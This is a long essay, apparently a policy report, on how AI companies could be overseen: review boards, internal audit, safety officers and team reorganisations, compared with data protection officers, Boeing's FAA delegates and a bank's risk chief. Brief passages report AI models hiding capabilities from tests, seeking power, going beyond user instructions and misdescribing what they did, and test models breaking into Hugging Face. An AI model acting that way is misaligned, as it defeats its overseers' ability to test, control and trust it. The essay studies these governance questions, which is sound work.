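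Yoshino and Lemos do not include a right to information among their minimum features. The Oversight Board can often manage without one because it can see the disputed post. A body judging an AI model would depend on test results, nearly all of which the company would hold. It would need the right to demand raw results and question the engineers who produced them, or it could be misled, as the IRB was by what it read about the fictitious device.

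### Deciding before a release

The most serious objection to the proposal is that the Oversight Board judges what Meta has already done, whereas the most important decisions about an AI model come before anyone outside the company can use it. An IRB is the closer parallel in timing, because it reviews research before it begins.

| | Institutional review board | Meta's Oversight Board |
|---|---|---|
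| What starts a review | A researcher needs approval | A user appeals or Meta refers a case |
| When the board decides | Before the study begins | After Meta has removed a post or left it up |
| If the board does nothing | The study cannot start | Meta's decision stands |
| What the decision covers | One study and later changes to it | One post, or one account's penalty |

Meta can restore a wrongly deleted post, and the delay usually does limited harm, but an AI company may be unable to undo a release. If it publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, anyone can keep a copy, so a later ruling against the release would achieve little. If the company runs the model on its own computers, it can still switch the model off, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. A ruling after release could then prevent further harm, but it couldn't undo harm already done.

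The Oversight Board also receives far more appeals from users than it can hear, so it can choose a typical case and expect its reasoning to guide thousands of similar ones. A leading AI company, by contrast, releases only a handful of major models a year, and each may have abilities that the last one lacked. A ruling on one model's ability to help with cyberattacks may be of little use in judging whether its successor can deceive users.

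Judging cases afterwards would still suit some disputes at AI companies. A user might complain that a chatbot gave dangerous medical advice, or that the company closed an account unfairly. Such complaints are numerous and specific, and the company can often correct the mistake. A body that published its reasoning could improve the company's rules without delaying any launch.

To oversee model releases, a company could combine features of the two designs. The review body would have secure funding, like the Oversight Board's, and publish its reasons, but a model that crossed an agreed level of capability could not be released without the body's approval. The body could check only whether the company had met conditions it set for itself in advance, such as completing a certain test or fixing a known flaw, rather than decide whether the model is safe in general. Outsiders can judge this more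 easily, and the company would find it harder to dismiss their conclusion as a matter of opinion.

A three-week delay for review can matter when competitors release new models every few months. A board that fears blame may also veto useful products, because nobody holds it responsible for the lost benefits. The Common Rule reduces this problem slightly by requiring the board to give written reasons for a refusal and let the researcher reply. Its exception for immediate hazards would also be useful, because an AI company should not have to wait for a meeting before it repairs a dangerous fault.

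AI companies sometimes stop a release without an outside veto. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled a planned model after tests found that it could go beyond a user's instructions and then fail to describe accurately what it had done, according to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026). Tests can therefore provide the evidence needed for a decision before launch. A board with binding power would matter most at a company that saw similar results and still wanted to release the model. OpenAI's safety committee can halt releases, but it is a committee of the company's board.

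Even a veto over releases may come too late. The models that broke into Hugging Face were still under test, and OpenAI never meant to release the main one. An IRB approves experiments on a drug long before a company can sell it. A similar AI board would review plans for dangerous tests, including how the company would keep the model off the internet and who could end the test.

The company would also have to report unexpected problems to the board promptly, as medical researchers do. OpenAI's security alert of June 27 would then have reached people outside the testing team who could suspend the work. They might not have suspended it, since OpenAI's own staff saw no need to stop the test. But a board that had asked beforehand how the test environment was sealed would have had a reason to take the alert more seriously.

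## Internal audit, safety officers and safety teams

A review board can judge only the evidence it receives. At an AI company, employees run most of the tests on a new model, and other employees check their work before a board sees the results. Either group can fail to pass on an alarming result, so it matters whom these employees report to and who can overrule them.

### One test and three lines

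Suppose an AI company wants to know whether its new model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. The Three Lines Model, a risk management framework from the Institute of Internal Auditors that most listed companies use, divides this work among three groups of staff.

The first line is the team that builds the model. It designs the test, asks the model several hundred questions about dangerous pathogens, and compares the answers with those of biologists. If the model does too well, the team has to deal with the danger.

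The second line is risk staff, who both help and challenge the team. For example, they might object that the team tested a version of the model that refuses dangerous questions, when a criminal could get around the refusals. The team then repeats the test with the refusals switched off, and the score rises.

The third line is internal audit. The auditors check whether the team followed the company's procedure, and whether the risk staff pressed their objection or dropped it as the launch date approached. They do not run the test or set the passing score. Because they report to the board's audit committee, an executive who wants to launch cannot edit their findings.

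Schuett (2023) explains in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that the chief risk officer tells the board how large a risk is, and the head of internal audit tells the board how far to trust that estimate.

The three lines model works only if each group keeps to its role. If risk staff design the weapons test, they end up checking their own work. *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (2023) therefore recommends that the board's audit committee examine whether the three lines work in practice, with help from an outside auditor if necessary.

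### Schuett's case for internal audit

Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), found no public sign that any leading AI developer had an internal audit function, a chief risk officer or a risk committee of the board. Some may have had them under other names or not announced them. Schuett uses "internal audit" to mean a permanent team that serves as the third line, while AI researchers often use it for any check a company makes of its own model.

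Much of the case for such a team rests on the weaknesses of tests like the one for biological weapons. Schuett identifies several ways a test can mislead a company, and suggests what auditors could do about each:

- The company may never test for a particular danger. Auditors can examine how it chooses its tests and find out what other developers test for.
- A result in the laboratory may not predict what the model does in ordinary use. Auditors can try to forecast later results from earlier ones, which would show executives how much weight the tests deserve.
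- The people who built the model often run the tests, and they want to release it. Auditors can sit in when the team discusses its results and question convenient interpretations.
- A model may come to recognise a test and hide what it can do. Auditors with enough technical skill can test for deception directly.

Auditors could also check whether a company follows its safety framework. If the framework requires a pause when safeguards are inadequate, the pause may cost so much that everyone involved has a strong reason to find the safeguards adequate. Schuett suggests that auditors attend meetings, interview staff and read documents to find out whether the company is complying only as a formality.

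Employees could also take concerns to internal auditors. Schuett imagines an engineer who sees early signs that a model is seeking power, and whose research lead threatens to fire her if she speaks up. Auditors do not work for the research lead and could take her case to the board. Unlike an ombuds, they could also open a formal investigation. Schuett acknowledges that hearing from whistleblowers is not a typical job for internal audit.

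Directors would benefit most from internal audit because they usually work part-time and depend on executives for information. The OpenAI directors who dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 reportedly believed he had withheld important information from them. The episode shows how much can depend on what a board knows, though Schuett does not claim that auditors would have changed the outcome, since many details remain private.

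Studies in other industries link internal audit to stronger financial controls and better fraud prevention, but they do not prove that auditing caused the improvement, because well-run companies may be more likely to hire good auditors. Auditors also miss a great deal, and in the figures Ganz and Koch cite, they exposed far less fraud than whistleblowers did. Auditing a test of dangerous capabilities is harder than looking for false invoices, because there is no agreed method for it.

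### Friction, capture and a shortage of auditors

Internal audit slows a company down. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4. Schuett thinks auditors would probably have found flaws in OpenAI's methods, and that correcting them could have added weeks or months. He argues that a delay can also benefit the company, citing the $100 billion in market value that Alphabet lost after Google's chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. But investors were reacting to visible errors. They would not punish a company for a hidden danger that its tests had missed, so fear of a falling share price gives executives little reason to welcome auditors who look for such dangers.

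Senior managers can also capture the auditors. Auditors formally answer to the board, but executives often influence them informally. An executive might praise auditors who raise only minor points, or offer the head of audit a better job in the business. Schuett cites research that describes independence from management as a constant struggle for internal auditors. He recommends adding outside auditors, independent teams that try to make models misbehave, and ethics boards. These can catch what a captured auditor leaves out, though companies can ignore them too, as Axon did with its ethics board.

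Internal auditors have traditionally concentrated on finance, and few people know both auditing and advanced AI. Schuett suggests that companies train some auditors in AI and some AI experts in auditing. The AI experts would understand the tests better, but many would have worked with the people they were checking or would hope to work with them later.

More checks do not always leave a board better informed. Directors who receive separate reports from compliance staff, internal auditors and outside testers, each with its own terms and thresholds, may stop reading closely. Schuett recommends a shared vocabulary and, where appropriate, joint reports. A joint report is easier to read, but it may hide a disagreement between testers and auditors that the directors need to know about.

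Schuett does not expect enough companies to set up an internal audit function voluntarily and thinks the law may eventually have to require one, as banking rules already do.

### How the EU Code divides responsibility

In July 2025, the European Union published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. The Code's safety and security chapter covers the most capable models and divides responsibility for their most serious risks into four parts. These closely match the Three Lines Model, with the board added above the three lines.

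| Responsibility in the Code | Who normally holds it | Their part in the weapons test |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Executives in charge of research or products, and managers under them | Run the test and fix the model |
| Support and monitoring | An executive with no responsibility for research or products, such as a chief risk officer | Challenge how the team ran the test |
| Assurance | A head of internal audit or someone equivalent, with outside help where appropriate | Check the work of both groups |
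| Oversight | A committee of the board or another independent body | Read the reports and question the executives |

The Code's most useful rule for an overseer separates monitoring from research and product development. An executive who runs both has to decide whether her own model is too dangerous to release. The Code also requires companies to give the people with these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power.

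If a company adopts this exact arrangement, the EU presumes that it has met the Code's requirement to define responsibilities clearly, but it may choose another that suits its structure. The Code does not give a chief risk officer or a head of audit a fixed term, so a signatory could fill every role in the table and still let the chief executive replace the risk officer after an unwelcome report.

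### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic has given much of the work of a chief risk officer to its Responsible Scaling Officer. The company promised to appoint the officer in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the newest on December 2.

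Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives one officer the power to apply the policy, interpret it and help write it. The officer approves decisions to develop or release models on the basis of risk assessments, and checks that major contracts fit the policy and that safety work gets enough resources. The officer also proposes changes to the policy, decides what it means in unclear cases, and receives reports that someone has broken it.

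The policy describes the officer only as "a designated member of staff". Its governance section does not say who appoints or removes the officer, how long the officer serves, or whom the officer reports to. The post also lacks the statutory protection that European law gives data protection officers. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, took the post in October 2024. A co-founder can say no to a chief executive more easily than a junior manager can, and Kaplan understands the models. But he also owns part of the company and helps lead its research, a role the EU Code would normally keep separate from monitoring.

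The Responsible Scaling Officer's main decisions concern Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. The company's experts assess the dangers of its models and draft the report, and colleagues look for gaps in the reasoning. The chief executive and the officer then decide together whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for plans to develop or release models.

The policy does not cover disagreements between the chief executive and the officer. Read literally, it requires both to approve, so the officer could block a release by refusing. But nothing in the policy stops the chief executive from replacing the officer with someone more agreeable. The board can also overrule them both, because it has authority over the company's executives and must approve changes to the policy.

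The chief executive and the officer normally make the decision before the board learns of it. They must then promptly send the report, their decision and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of Anthropic's directors. If the criticism includes a serious objection, directors can question the decision, but the model may already be in use by then.

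If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that its models add little to the risks competitors already create, the board and the trust must approve the Risk Report themselves. The stronger check is sensible here because a company can use its rivals' behaviour to excuse almost anything. The policy doesn't specify who decides whether Anthropic is relying on this argument enough to trigger the requirement.

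Anthropic has strengthened some checks on the officer. Complaints about the officer used to go to the company's president, but the current policy requires that at least one director also be able to receive them. Employees can take other complaints to an executive who does not report to the officer, and the board gets a summary of complaints every quarter. In March 2026 the company published an informal way for staff to ask whether something might break the policy, which could suit an employee not ready to accuse anyone.

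At least 200 employees also receive each final Risk Report without redactions. If the public version omits something important, many of them can notice, though they may not have the power to correct it.

Anthropic does not call any of this internal audit. It promises regular internal reviews of how it carries out the policy, but does not say who will conduct them or whether the reviewers will report to the board. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether the company followed its main procedures, but does not judge whether its decisions were right. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August also includes a review by Claude, the company's own AI model, of the risk assessment. Claude may catch errors that people miss, but Anthropic trains it, and Claude's possible misbehaviour is one of the risks under review.

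In 2024, after the policy's first year, Anthropic listed several lapses in its public log of changes (Anthropic 2026). The company had completed one round of tests three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, and extended the interval between tests from three months to six so that staff would not have to rush. Few companies disclose such lapses, and the reason for the extension is plausible. But Anthropic found its own lapses, decided how serious they were and then relaxed one of the rules it had broken. Under the Three Lines Model, independent auditors would have reported separately to the board on whether the lapses were minor.

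### The nearest roles at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI has no single equivalent of the Responsible Scaling Officer. Its Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do about dangerous capabilities, and the company's leaders decide. Other staff run the tests and build the safeguards, and until July 2026 most of them worked under Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems.

That month Heidecke left, and OpenAI merged its safety and research teams under Mia Glaese, who took the new post of vice president of research and safety. Chief research officer Mark Chen announced the change in a staff memo, according to a Wired report relayed in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems. It was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research leader.

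Glaese's title combines two jobs that the EU Code normally separates. This is not necessarily a breach, because the Code allows other arrangements and OpenAI may have given the Code's monitoring role to another executive. But a safety researcher who wants to delay a model now reports, through Jain, to an executive who is also responsible for research.

Google DeepMind relies on councils of senior staff. Its Responsibility and Safety Council reviews projects against Google's AI principles, and another council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, deals with the dangers of more powerful AI. Under the company's Frontier Safety Framework, when a model nears a dangerous level of capability, the company submits its response plan to bodies like these for approval. A chief executive would find it harder to silence a council than to replace one officer. But each member can assume that someone else will object,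 and if nobody does, outsiders do not know whom to blame.

None of these officers and councils has published protection against dismissal or reorganisation. Several earlier safety and ethics teams had none either.

### Google's Ethical AI team

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team, which studied the harms of the company's technology and published its findings. In 2020 Gebru, Mitchell and several colleagues wrote a paper about the dangers of large language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots. The paper discussed the models' environmental harm and their tendency to repeat prejudices from their training text. Google was already using such models in its search engine.

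Google managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of its Google authors. She asked who had reviewed it and offered to discuss a departure date if the company would not meet her conditions. In December 2020 Google replied that it was accepting her resignation immediately, but Gebru says it fired her. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, wrote that the paper had ignored relevant research and "didn't meet our bar for publication".

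Dean's criticisms may have been reasonable, but conferences have their own reviewers to catch missing references. That month, Reuters reported that Google had introduced an extra review for papers on sensitive topics, and that managers had asked some researchers to take a more positive tone. Such a review lets the company influence what its critics publish without banning criticism.

In February 2021 Google also dismissed Mitchell, who had been searching her work emails for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru. Google said she had broken its rules by moving confidential files out of the company. It put the team under another executive, Marian Croak, and later announced plans to double its AI ethics researchers to 200.

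Google's ethics research survived and even grew on paper, but the team lost its leaders and much of its confidence that it could publish unwelcome results. Of the seven questions, the decisive ones were who could remove the overseer and whether the overseer could publish, neither of which can be judged from the number of researchers.

### Microsoft's Ethics and Society team

Microsoft's Ethics and Society team worked with designers and engineers to turn the company's responsible AI principles into product features. It had about 30 members in 2020. A reorganisation in October 2022 moved most of them to other teams and left about seven, according to Platformer, a technology newsletter. Microsoft laid off the rest in March 2023 as part of 10,000 job cuts across the company, while it was racing to add OpenAI's models to its products.

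Platformer obtained a recording of the meeting at which John Montgomery, a Microsoft vice president, explained the reorganisation. He told staff that top executives were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly. He also said the work was moving into the teams that built the products rather than disappearing.

Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which sets company-wide rules, and said it had added people responsible for AI ethics across its product teams. That is a serious defence, because seven people could not have followed every Microsoft product. But former members of the seven-person team said their job had been to show product teams how to apply the rules, which those teams did not always know.

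Microsoft's management had sidelined the team before abolishing it. Before the company tested an image generator based on OpenAI's technology, team members warned in a memo that the tool could copy the styles of living artists and damage their livelihoods. They proposed ways to reduce the harm, but according to Platformer, Microsoft launched the test without adopting them.

### OpenAI's teams

In July 2023 OpenAI created the Superalignment team, led by co-founder Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to find ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to use over four years. Without computing power, AI researchers cannot run experiments on large models.

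Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it. Leike wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received close to 20% and had repeatedly had its requests turned down by the company.

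OpenAI did not publish how much computing power it had in July 2023 or how much the team used, so outsiders could not easily check whether it kept the promise. It could also have kept the promise by providing most of the computing power in the fourth year, which the team never reached. An overseer has little independence if management can postpone its budget, even when the company has publicly announced the amount.

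OpenAI said it was integrating the team's work more deeply into its other research. Co-founder John Schulman took over alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, but he moved to Anthropic three months later.

In October 2024 OpenAI also broke up its AGI Readiness team, which advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for AI that matches human abilities across most tasks. Its leader, Miles Brundage, left the company because he wanted to publish more freely and reduce the bias that comes from working for a company. The other members moved to other teams. Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready for AI at that level, and that he did not think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial.

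A month earlier OpenAI had formed a Mission Alignment team under Joshua Achiam, partly to help employees and the public understand the company's mission. OpenAI disbanded the team in February 2026, moved its six or seven members to other teams, gave Achiam the title of chief futurist, and described the change as a routine reorganisation. The team explained the mission more than it checked management, so its closure is weaker evidence of lost oversight than the end of Superalignment.

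In the latest case, which is in dispute, the Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. The company's models had broken into Hugging Face weeks earlier. Senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with separate people responsible for biological risks and for cyberattacks. The company reportedly described the change as streamlining before it sold shares to the public.

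OpenAI replied that it had "not disbanded the Preparedness team" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). A spokesperson said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI's ability to improve itself all reported to Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story. OpenAI and the newspaper both say that specialists in different teams now hold the responsibilities, but they disagree about whether those specialists still form a team.

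### Telling integration from abolition

Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have all argued, in some form, that safety work belongs close to the people who build products. The argument has merit. A specialist who joins a product team at the start can change a design in an afternoon, while a central team may not see the product until any change would threaten the launch. Engineers may also come to treat safety as someone else's job if a separate department handles it.

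Once integrated, the specialist usually works for the person she is supposed to challenge. In the Three Lines Model, integration puts more safety staff in the first line, where they are useful, but it abolishes the independent check on their work if nobody remains in the second line to question them. A company can lose that check without cutting any employees or tests, so layoffs are a poor guide to whether it still exists.

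Records from before and after a reorganisation would help show whether closing a central safety team reduces a company's safety work. Useful records include the share of staff time and computing power that goes to safety, measured in the same way each year, and the list of tests completed before each release. If the list gets shorter or the tests start later after the team closes, the company has lost some of its safety work along with the team.

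Reporting lines are just as important. Outsiders would need to know who sets the specialists' pay, and whether the specialists can take an objection to the board without asking the head of product. They would also need to know whether anyone still compares results across subjects. A model might be slightly too good at both biology and hacking, and two specialists could each approve it without seeing that someone could use both abilities in the same attack. According to OpenAI, Jain would put the results together.

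The most persuasive evidence would be a company's published record of how often safety staff asked for a delay or a change, and how often they got it. In September 2026, OpenAI decided to cancel a planned model after safety tests. This counts in its favour because the decision came after both of that summer's reorganisations, but it does not show whether specialists who report to a research leader can win an argument when that leader still wants to release the model.

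Companies are unlikely to publish all of this, since some of it would reveal their plans to competitors. Internal auditors could examine it in confidence and tell the board whether a reorganisation had weakened the checks on management. They could do the same for the internal safety teams that six companies have promised the White House, starting by checking who can close each team.

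## Officers whose independence is set by law

A company that creates a safety officer by its own policy, as Anthropic did with its Responsible Scaling Officer, can change the job whenever it likes, but it has less freedom when a law defines the role. EU law forbids companies to instruct their data protection officers, Boeing employs engineers who check its aircraft on behalf of the US aviation regulator, and British banks need the regulators' approval for their chief risk officers. All of these people are still paid by the company they check.

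### The data protection officer

Since May 2018, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has required public authorities to appoint a data protection officer. Companies must also appoint one if their core business involves monitoring people, or handling sensitive data such as health records, on a large scale. The officer advises the organisation, monitors whether it obeys the law and deals with the national data protection authority.

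Suppose a supermarket chain wants to install cameras that recognise returning shoppers. Under the GDPR's *Article 38 Position of the data protection officer*, the chain must involve its officer "properly and in a timely manner", so managers must consult the officer before installing the cameras. They must also assess the risks to shoppers' privacy and ask for the officer's advice on that assessment. The chain must give the officer enough resources and access to the relevant data and systems. Nobody may tell the officer how to do the job, and the officer reports directly to the highest level of management.

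If the officer advises against the cameras, the chain may install them anyway, but it may not dismiss or penalise the officer for the advice. Ignoring the advice is risky, because the officer must cooperate with the data protection authority, which can investigate the cameras. A company that breaks the rules on data protection officers can be fined up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The officer is bound by secrecy, however, and so cannot normally take an objection to the press.

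### Dismissal by reorganisation

The GDPR forbids a company to dismiss its data protection officer for doing the job, but the company can give another reason. Leistritz, a German company, appointed its head of legal affairs to the role in February 2018 and gave her notice that July, saying that a reorganisation would move both legal advice and data protection to outside suppliers.

German law protects data protection officers more strongly than the GDPR does. If the law requires a company to have one, the company can dismiss an employee in that post only for just cause, meaning a reason serious enough to end the employment without notice. The protection lasts for a year after the employee leaves the post. The lower German courts held that a reorganisation was not just cause. Germany's Federal Labour Court then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether a country could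 go further than the GDPR.

The CJEU's *Leistritz AG v LH* (2022) confirmed that national law may give data protection officers more protection than the GDPR, which bans only dismissals connected with the officer's tasks. But a company must still be able to remove an officer who lacks the necessary skills or does the job badly. Germany's Federal Labour Court later ruled the dismissal in the case invalid.

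The German rule protects officers from being removed through a reorganisation, which is how DeepMind Health's reviewers and OpenAI's Superalignment team were disbanded. An officer protected only by the GDPR would have to persuade a court that the reorganisation was really a punishment.

A company can still avoid the German rule by hiring an outside officer. The lawyer Thomas Helbing points out in *CJEU, judgment of 22 June 2022, C-534/20, Leistritz* that the extra protection covers only employees. The GDPR's narrower ban also applies to contractors, but they depend on their service contracts for any other protection.

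### An officer with two jobs

Protection against dismissal can also keep the wrong person in the post. At the German chipmaker X-FAB, one employee was both data protection officer and chair of the works council, which represents the staff. In December 2017, at the request of the state of Thuringia's data protection regulator, X-FAB removed him as data protection officer. The company argued that the two roles conflicted.

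In *X-FAB Dresden GmbH & Co. KG v FC* (2023), the CJEU held that a data protection officer may have other duties, but that deciding why and how the company uses personal data creates a conflict of interest, because the officer would then have to review those decisions. National courts must apply this test to the facts of each case. In June 2023, Germany's Federal Labour Court found that chairing the works council was incompatible with the post and upheld the officer's removal.

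The test is useful beyond privacy because it depends on what a person decides rather than their title. A legal adviser might pass it, while a head of marketing who chooses which customers to track would fail.

But the X-FAB dispute lasted five and a half years, and legal protection is worth less to an officer who has to wait that long for an answer. A dispute in Liechtenstein has also been slow. According to the University of Liechtenstein's *Written Observations* (2025), the country's State Court set aside a Supreme Court decision on its dismissal rules as arbitrary, and the case later reached the EFTA Court, which also serves Iceland and Norway.

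### What officers and their employers reported

In 2023, 25 data protection authorities examined how the rules worked in practice, mostly by questionnaire. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings the authorities together, published the findings in *2023 Coordinated Enforcement Action Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024). The report draws on 17,490 replies, 15,108 from organisations and only 2,382 from officers. Its percentages are averages or medians of the national results.

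No more than 4.35% of respondents in any country reported that an officer had been dismissed or punished for doing the job. Employers wrote most of the replies, though, and had little reason to report this. They were more willing to admit to less overt interference. In the median country, 14% of respondents said the officer received instructions on how to do the job, which the GDPR forbids.

Employers also had influence over officers through their budgets. Among officers who had a budget, a median of 47% managed it themselves. One authority warned that the others might hesitate to criticise their organisation for fear of budget cuts. Fewer than half of officers worked full time. In countries that surveyed only the private sector, an average of 91% of respondents considered the officer's resources sufficient, compared with 66% in countries that surveyed only public bodies. Public bodies evidently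 did not always have the staff to meet their legal duties.

Many officers had duties that could fail the X-FAB test. A median of 17% of respondents said the officer took part in decisions about how to use personal data. About a third said the officer drafted or carried out privacy risk assessments, although the officer's job is to advise on and check them. Up to 15 authorities reported likely conflicts of interest or other risks to officers' independence.

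Officers gave a less favourable picture than organisations did:

| Average share of respondents saying that | Organisations | Officers |
|---|---|---|
| The officer always has enough information | 54.7% | 39.5% |
| The organisation consults the officer on every data protection issue | 27.9% | 20.8% |
| The organisation follows the officer's opinions very well | 60.7% | 47.3% |

Part of the gap may reflect differences between countries, because most authorities surveyed either organisations or officers, and only two surveyed both. But even by their own account, organisations fall well short of the law, which requires them to involve the officer in every data protection issue.

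Officers often lacked direct access to top management too. On average, 17% of respondents said the officer was not expected to report to the highest level at all, and the most common answer was that the officer was expected to do so once or twice a year. A median of only 35% of respondents said their organisation always recorded its reasons for rejecting the officer's advice. Without such a record, a regulator cannot easily tell whether managers considered a warning or ignored it.

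The EDPB recommends writing officers' duties and working conditions into an engagement letter and letting them collect evidence of interference. It also wants clearer guidance on conflicts of interest, because officers are taking on new roles under recent EU digital laws. Those laws include the AI Act, which many officers now have to learn on top of their existing work.

### Boeing's engineers who act for the regulator

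Data protection officers can only advise, but some Boeing engineers decide on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) whether parts of an aircraft meet the agency's safety rules. The FAA delegates this work because it has too few staff to check everything, and because the manufacturer's engineers know the designs better than anyone else. Regulators in other countries delegate work for the same reasons.

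At the time of the 737 MAX, an airliner that the FAA approved in March 2017, the process had four main steps:

1. The FAA authorised Boeing to carry out certification work. Boeing then chose and managed the employees who did it, known as authorized representatives. It had about 1,500 of them.
2. For each new aircraft, the FAA decided which checks to delegate. It was supposed to keep new or safety-critical designs for itself.
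3. A representative examined the test results and documents for a system and decided whether it complied with the rules.
4. The FAA reviewed the representatives' work, concentrating on the greatest risks, and approved the aircraft's design.

Before a reform that began in 2005, the FAA appointed individual Boeing engineers as representatives, and they dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. After the reform, Boeing appointed the representatives itself, and its managers filtered their questions and concerns. This spared the FAA's experts many enquiries, but a worried engineer normally had to go through Boeing to reach the regulator.

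The FAA also delegated more of the 737 MAX certification work to Boeing as the project went on. In 2013 it gave Boeing 28 of 87 tasks, and by November 2016 Boeing had 79 of 91. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had about 45 employees, roughly half of them engineers.

### The 737 MAX warnings

Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control. Boeing had designed the software to act on a single sensor's reading, and most pilots didn't know it existed.

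The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes how an engineer serving as an authorized representative of the FAA raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016 about repeated activation of MCAS and the effect of faulty sensor data. His colleagues dismissed the concerns or failed to investigate them thoroughly. He did not tell the FAA, and no rule required him to.

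Protection from dismissal would not have been enough here, because the representative did speak up, but only to colleagues at Boeing. A duty to inform the FAA could have taken the decision away from those colleagues. It might not have changed the outcome, because the committee also found cases in which FAA managers overruled their own experts and sided with Boeing, including one about the 737 MAX's rudder cables and another about the 787's lightning protection.

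In November 2016, four months before the FAA approved the aircraft, Boeing surveyed its representatives about undue pressure. More than 520 replied, and 39% said they had experienced it, 80% of them more than once. Respondents blamed heavy workloads, tight schedules and the confusion of serving both Boeing and the FAA.

Dennis Muilenburg, Boeing's chief executive, told the committee in 2019 that 97% of the employees surveyed understood how to report undue pressure. But DeFazio and Larsen, who led the committee's investigation, told their colleagues that 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Most of those who worried presumably knew the procedure but didn't trust it.

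Only about a third of the representatives replied to the survey, and those who had felt pressure may have been more likely to reply. The survey also does not show how many of those who felt pressure gave in. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the 2020 report, but reviews by an international group of regulators and by the US Transportation Department's inspector general support much of its account of the delegation.

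The pressure persisted despite a settlement between Boeing and the FAA that took effect in January 2016, ten months before the survey. Boeing paid $12 million and agreed that the two most senior managers of the representatives would not advocate for the company. The FAA sent Boeing two more letters of investigation about possible undue pressure, in June 2019 and March 2020, according to Claims Journal (2020).

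### The 2020 reform and its results

Congress tightened the rules in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve each new representative at a maker of large airliners and let representatives contact its staff directly. Supervisors who interfere with a representative's work face fines. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS, and the FAA must review the assumptions behind critical new designs before it delegates the checks.

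The law also created an expert panel to examine how manufacturers treated their representatives. The panel reported in February 2024, seven weeks after a door plug blew off a 737 MAX in flight. It found that Boeing had changed how it managed its representatives, leaving fewer opportunities for interference and retaliation. But Boeing could still retaliate through salaries and the rankings it used to decide whom to lay off.

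In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million, a small fraction of the price of one aircraft, for a series of safety violations. In one of them, a representative had found that a 737 MAX did not comply, and an employee had pressed the representative to sign it off anyway so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule. The pressure had continued under the new law, but the representative had still made the unwelcome finding, and the FAA now had a specific offence to punish.

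### Paul Moore and HBOS

Paul Moore had no special protection as head of group regulatory risk at HBOS, then one of Britain's largest banks. He later told a parliamentary committee that he had warned the board in 2004 that the bank was growing too fast and that it discouraged people from challenging its sales culture. The chief executive, James Crosby, dismissed him that November as part of a reorganisation. Moore said that his successor came from sales and had never managed risk.

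Moore brought a whistleblower claim, which HBOS settled on terms that required him to keep quiet. The bank also asked its auditor, KPMG, to investigate his allegations. KPMG was therefore examining complaints against a client, and it rejected them. In 2008 HBOS came close to collapse, and a rival, Lloyds TSB, took it over with the help of public money.

Moore made his allegations public in February 2009. Crosby, by then deputy chairman of the financial regulator, denied them but resigned from that post. The bank's later losses do not prove Moore right on every point, because his best-known review concerned sales to ordinary customers, while the heaviest losses came from loans to companies. However, a parliamentary inquiry in 2013 found that the risk department had low status and that its leaders lacked experience in managing risk. These leaders also hoped to be promoted to other parts of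 the bank, which gave them a reason not to make enemies there.

British rules now make it harder to remove such an officer quietly. Since 2014 a large bank has needed its board's approval to remove the head of risk, who must also have direct access to the board. Since 2016 regulators have had to approve a chief risk officer before appointment, and the bank must make a named director responsible for protecting the risk department's independence. The regulators can fine a chief risk officer personally for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach of the rules in their area.

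With these rules in place, Crosby could not have removed a head of risk on his own. The board might still have agreed with him, since the 2013 inquiry concluded that HBOS's directors had deluded themselves about how well they governed the bank. The regulators could at least have refused to approve a successor who had never managed risk. Personal liability gives the officer another reason to put a warning in writing, but it may also encourage officers to write long reports mainly to protect themselves.

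### The employer's remaining influence

A law can prevent an open dismissal more easily than a small pay rise. Dismissal happens on a known date, and the employer usually gives a reason, which a court can test. An engineer who receives a smaller bonus than her colleagues may never learn whether an unwelcome finding was the cause.

| | Data protection officer | Boeing's representatives since the reform | Chief risk officer at a large UK bank |
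|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the officer | The organisation | Boeing, with the FAA's approval | The bank, with the regulators' approval |
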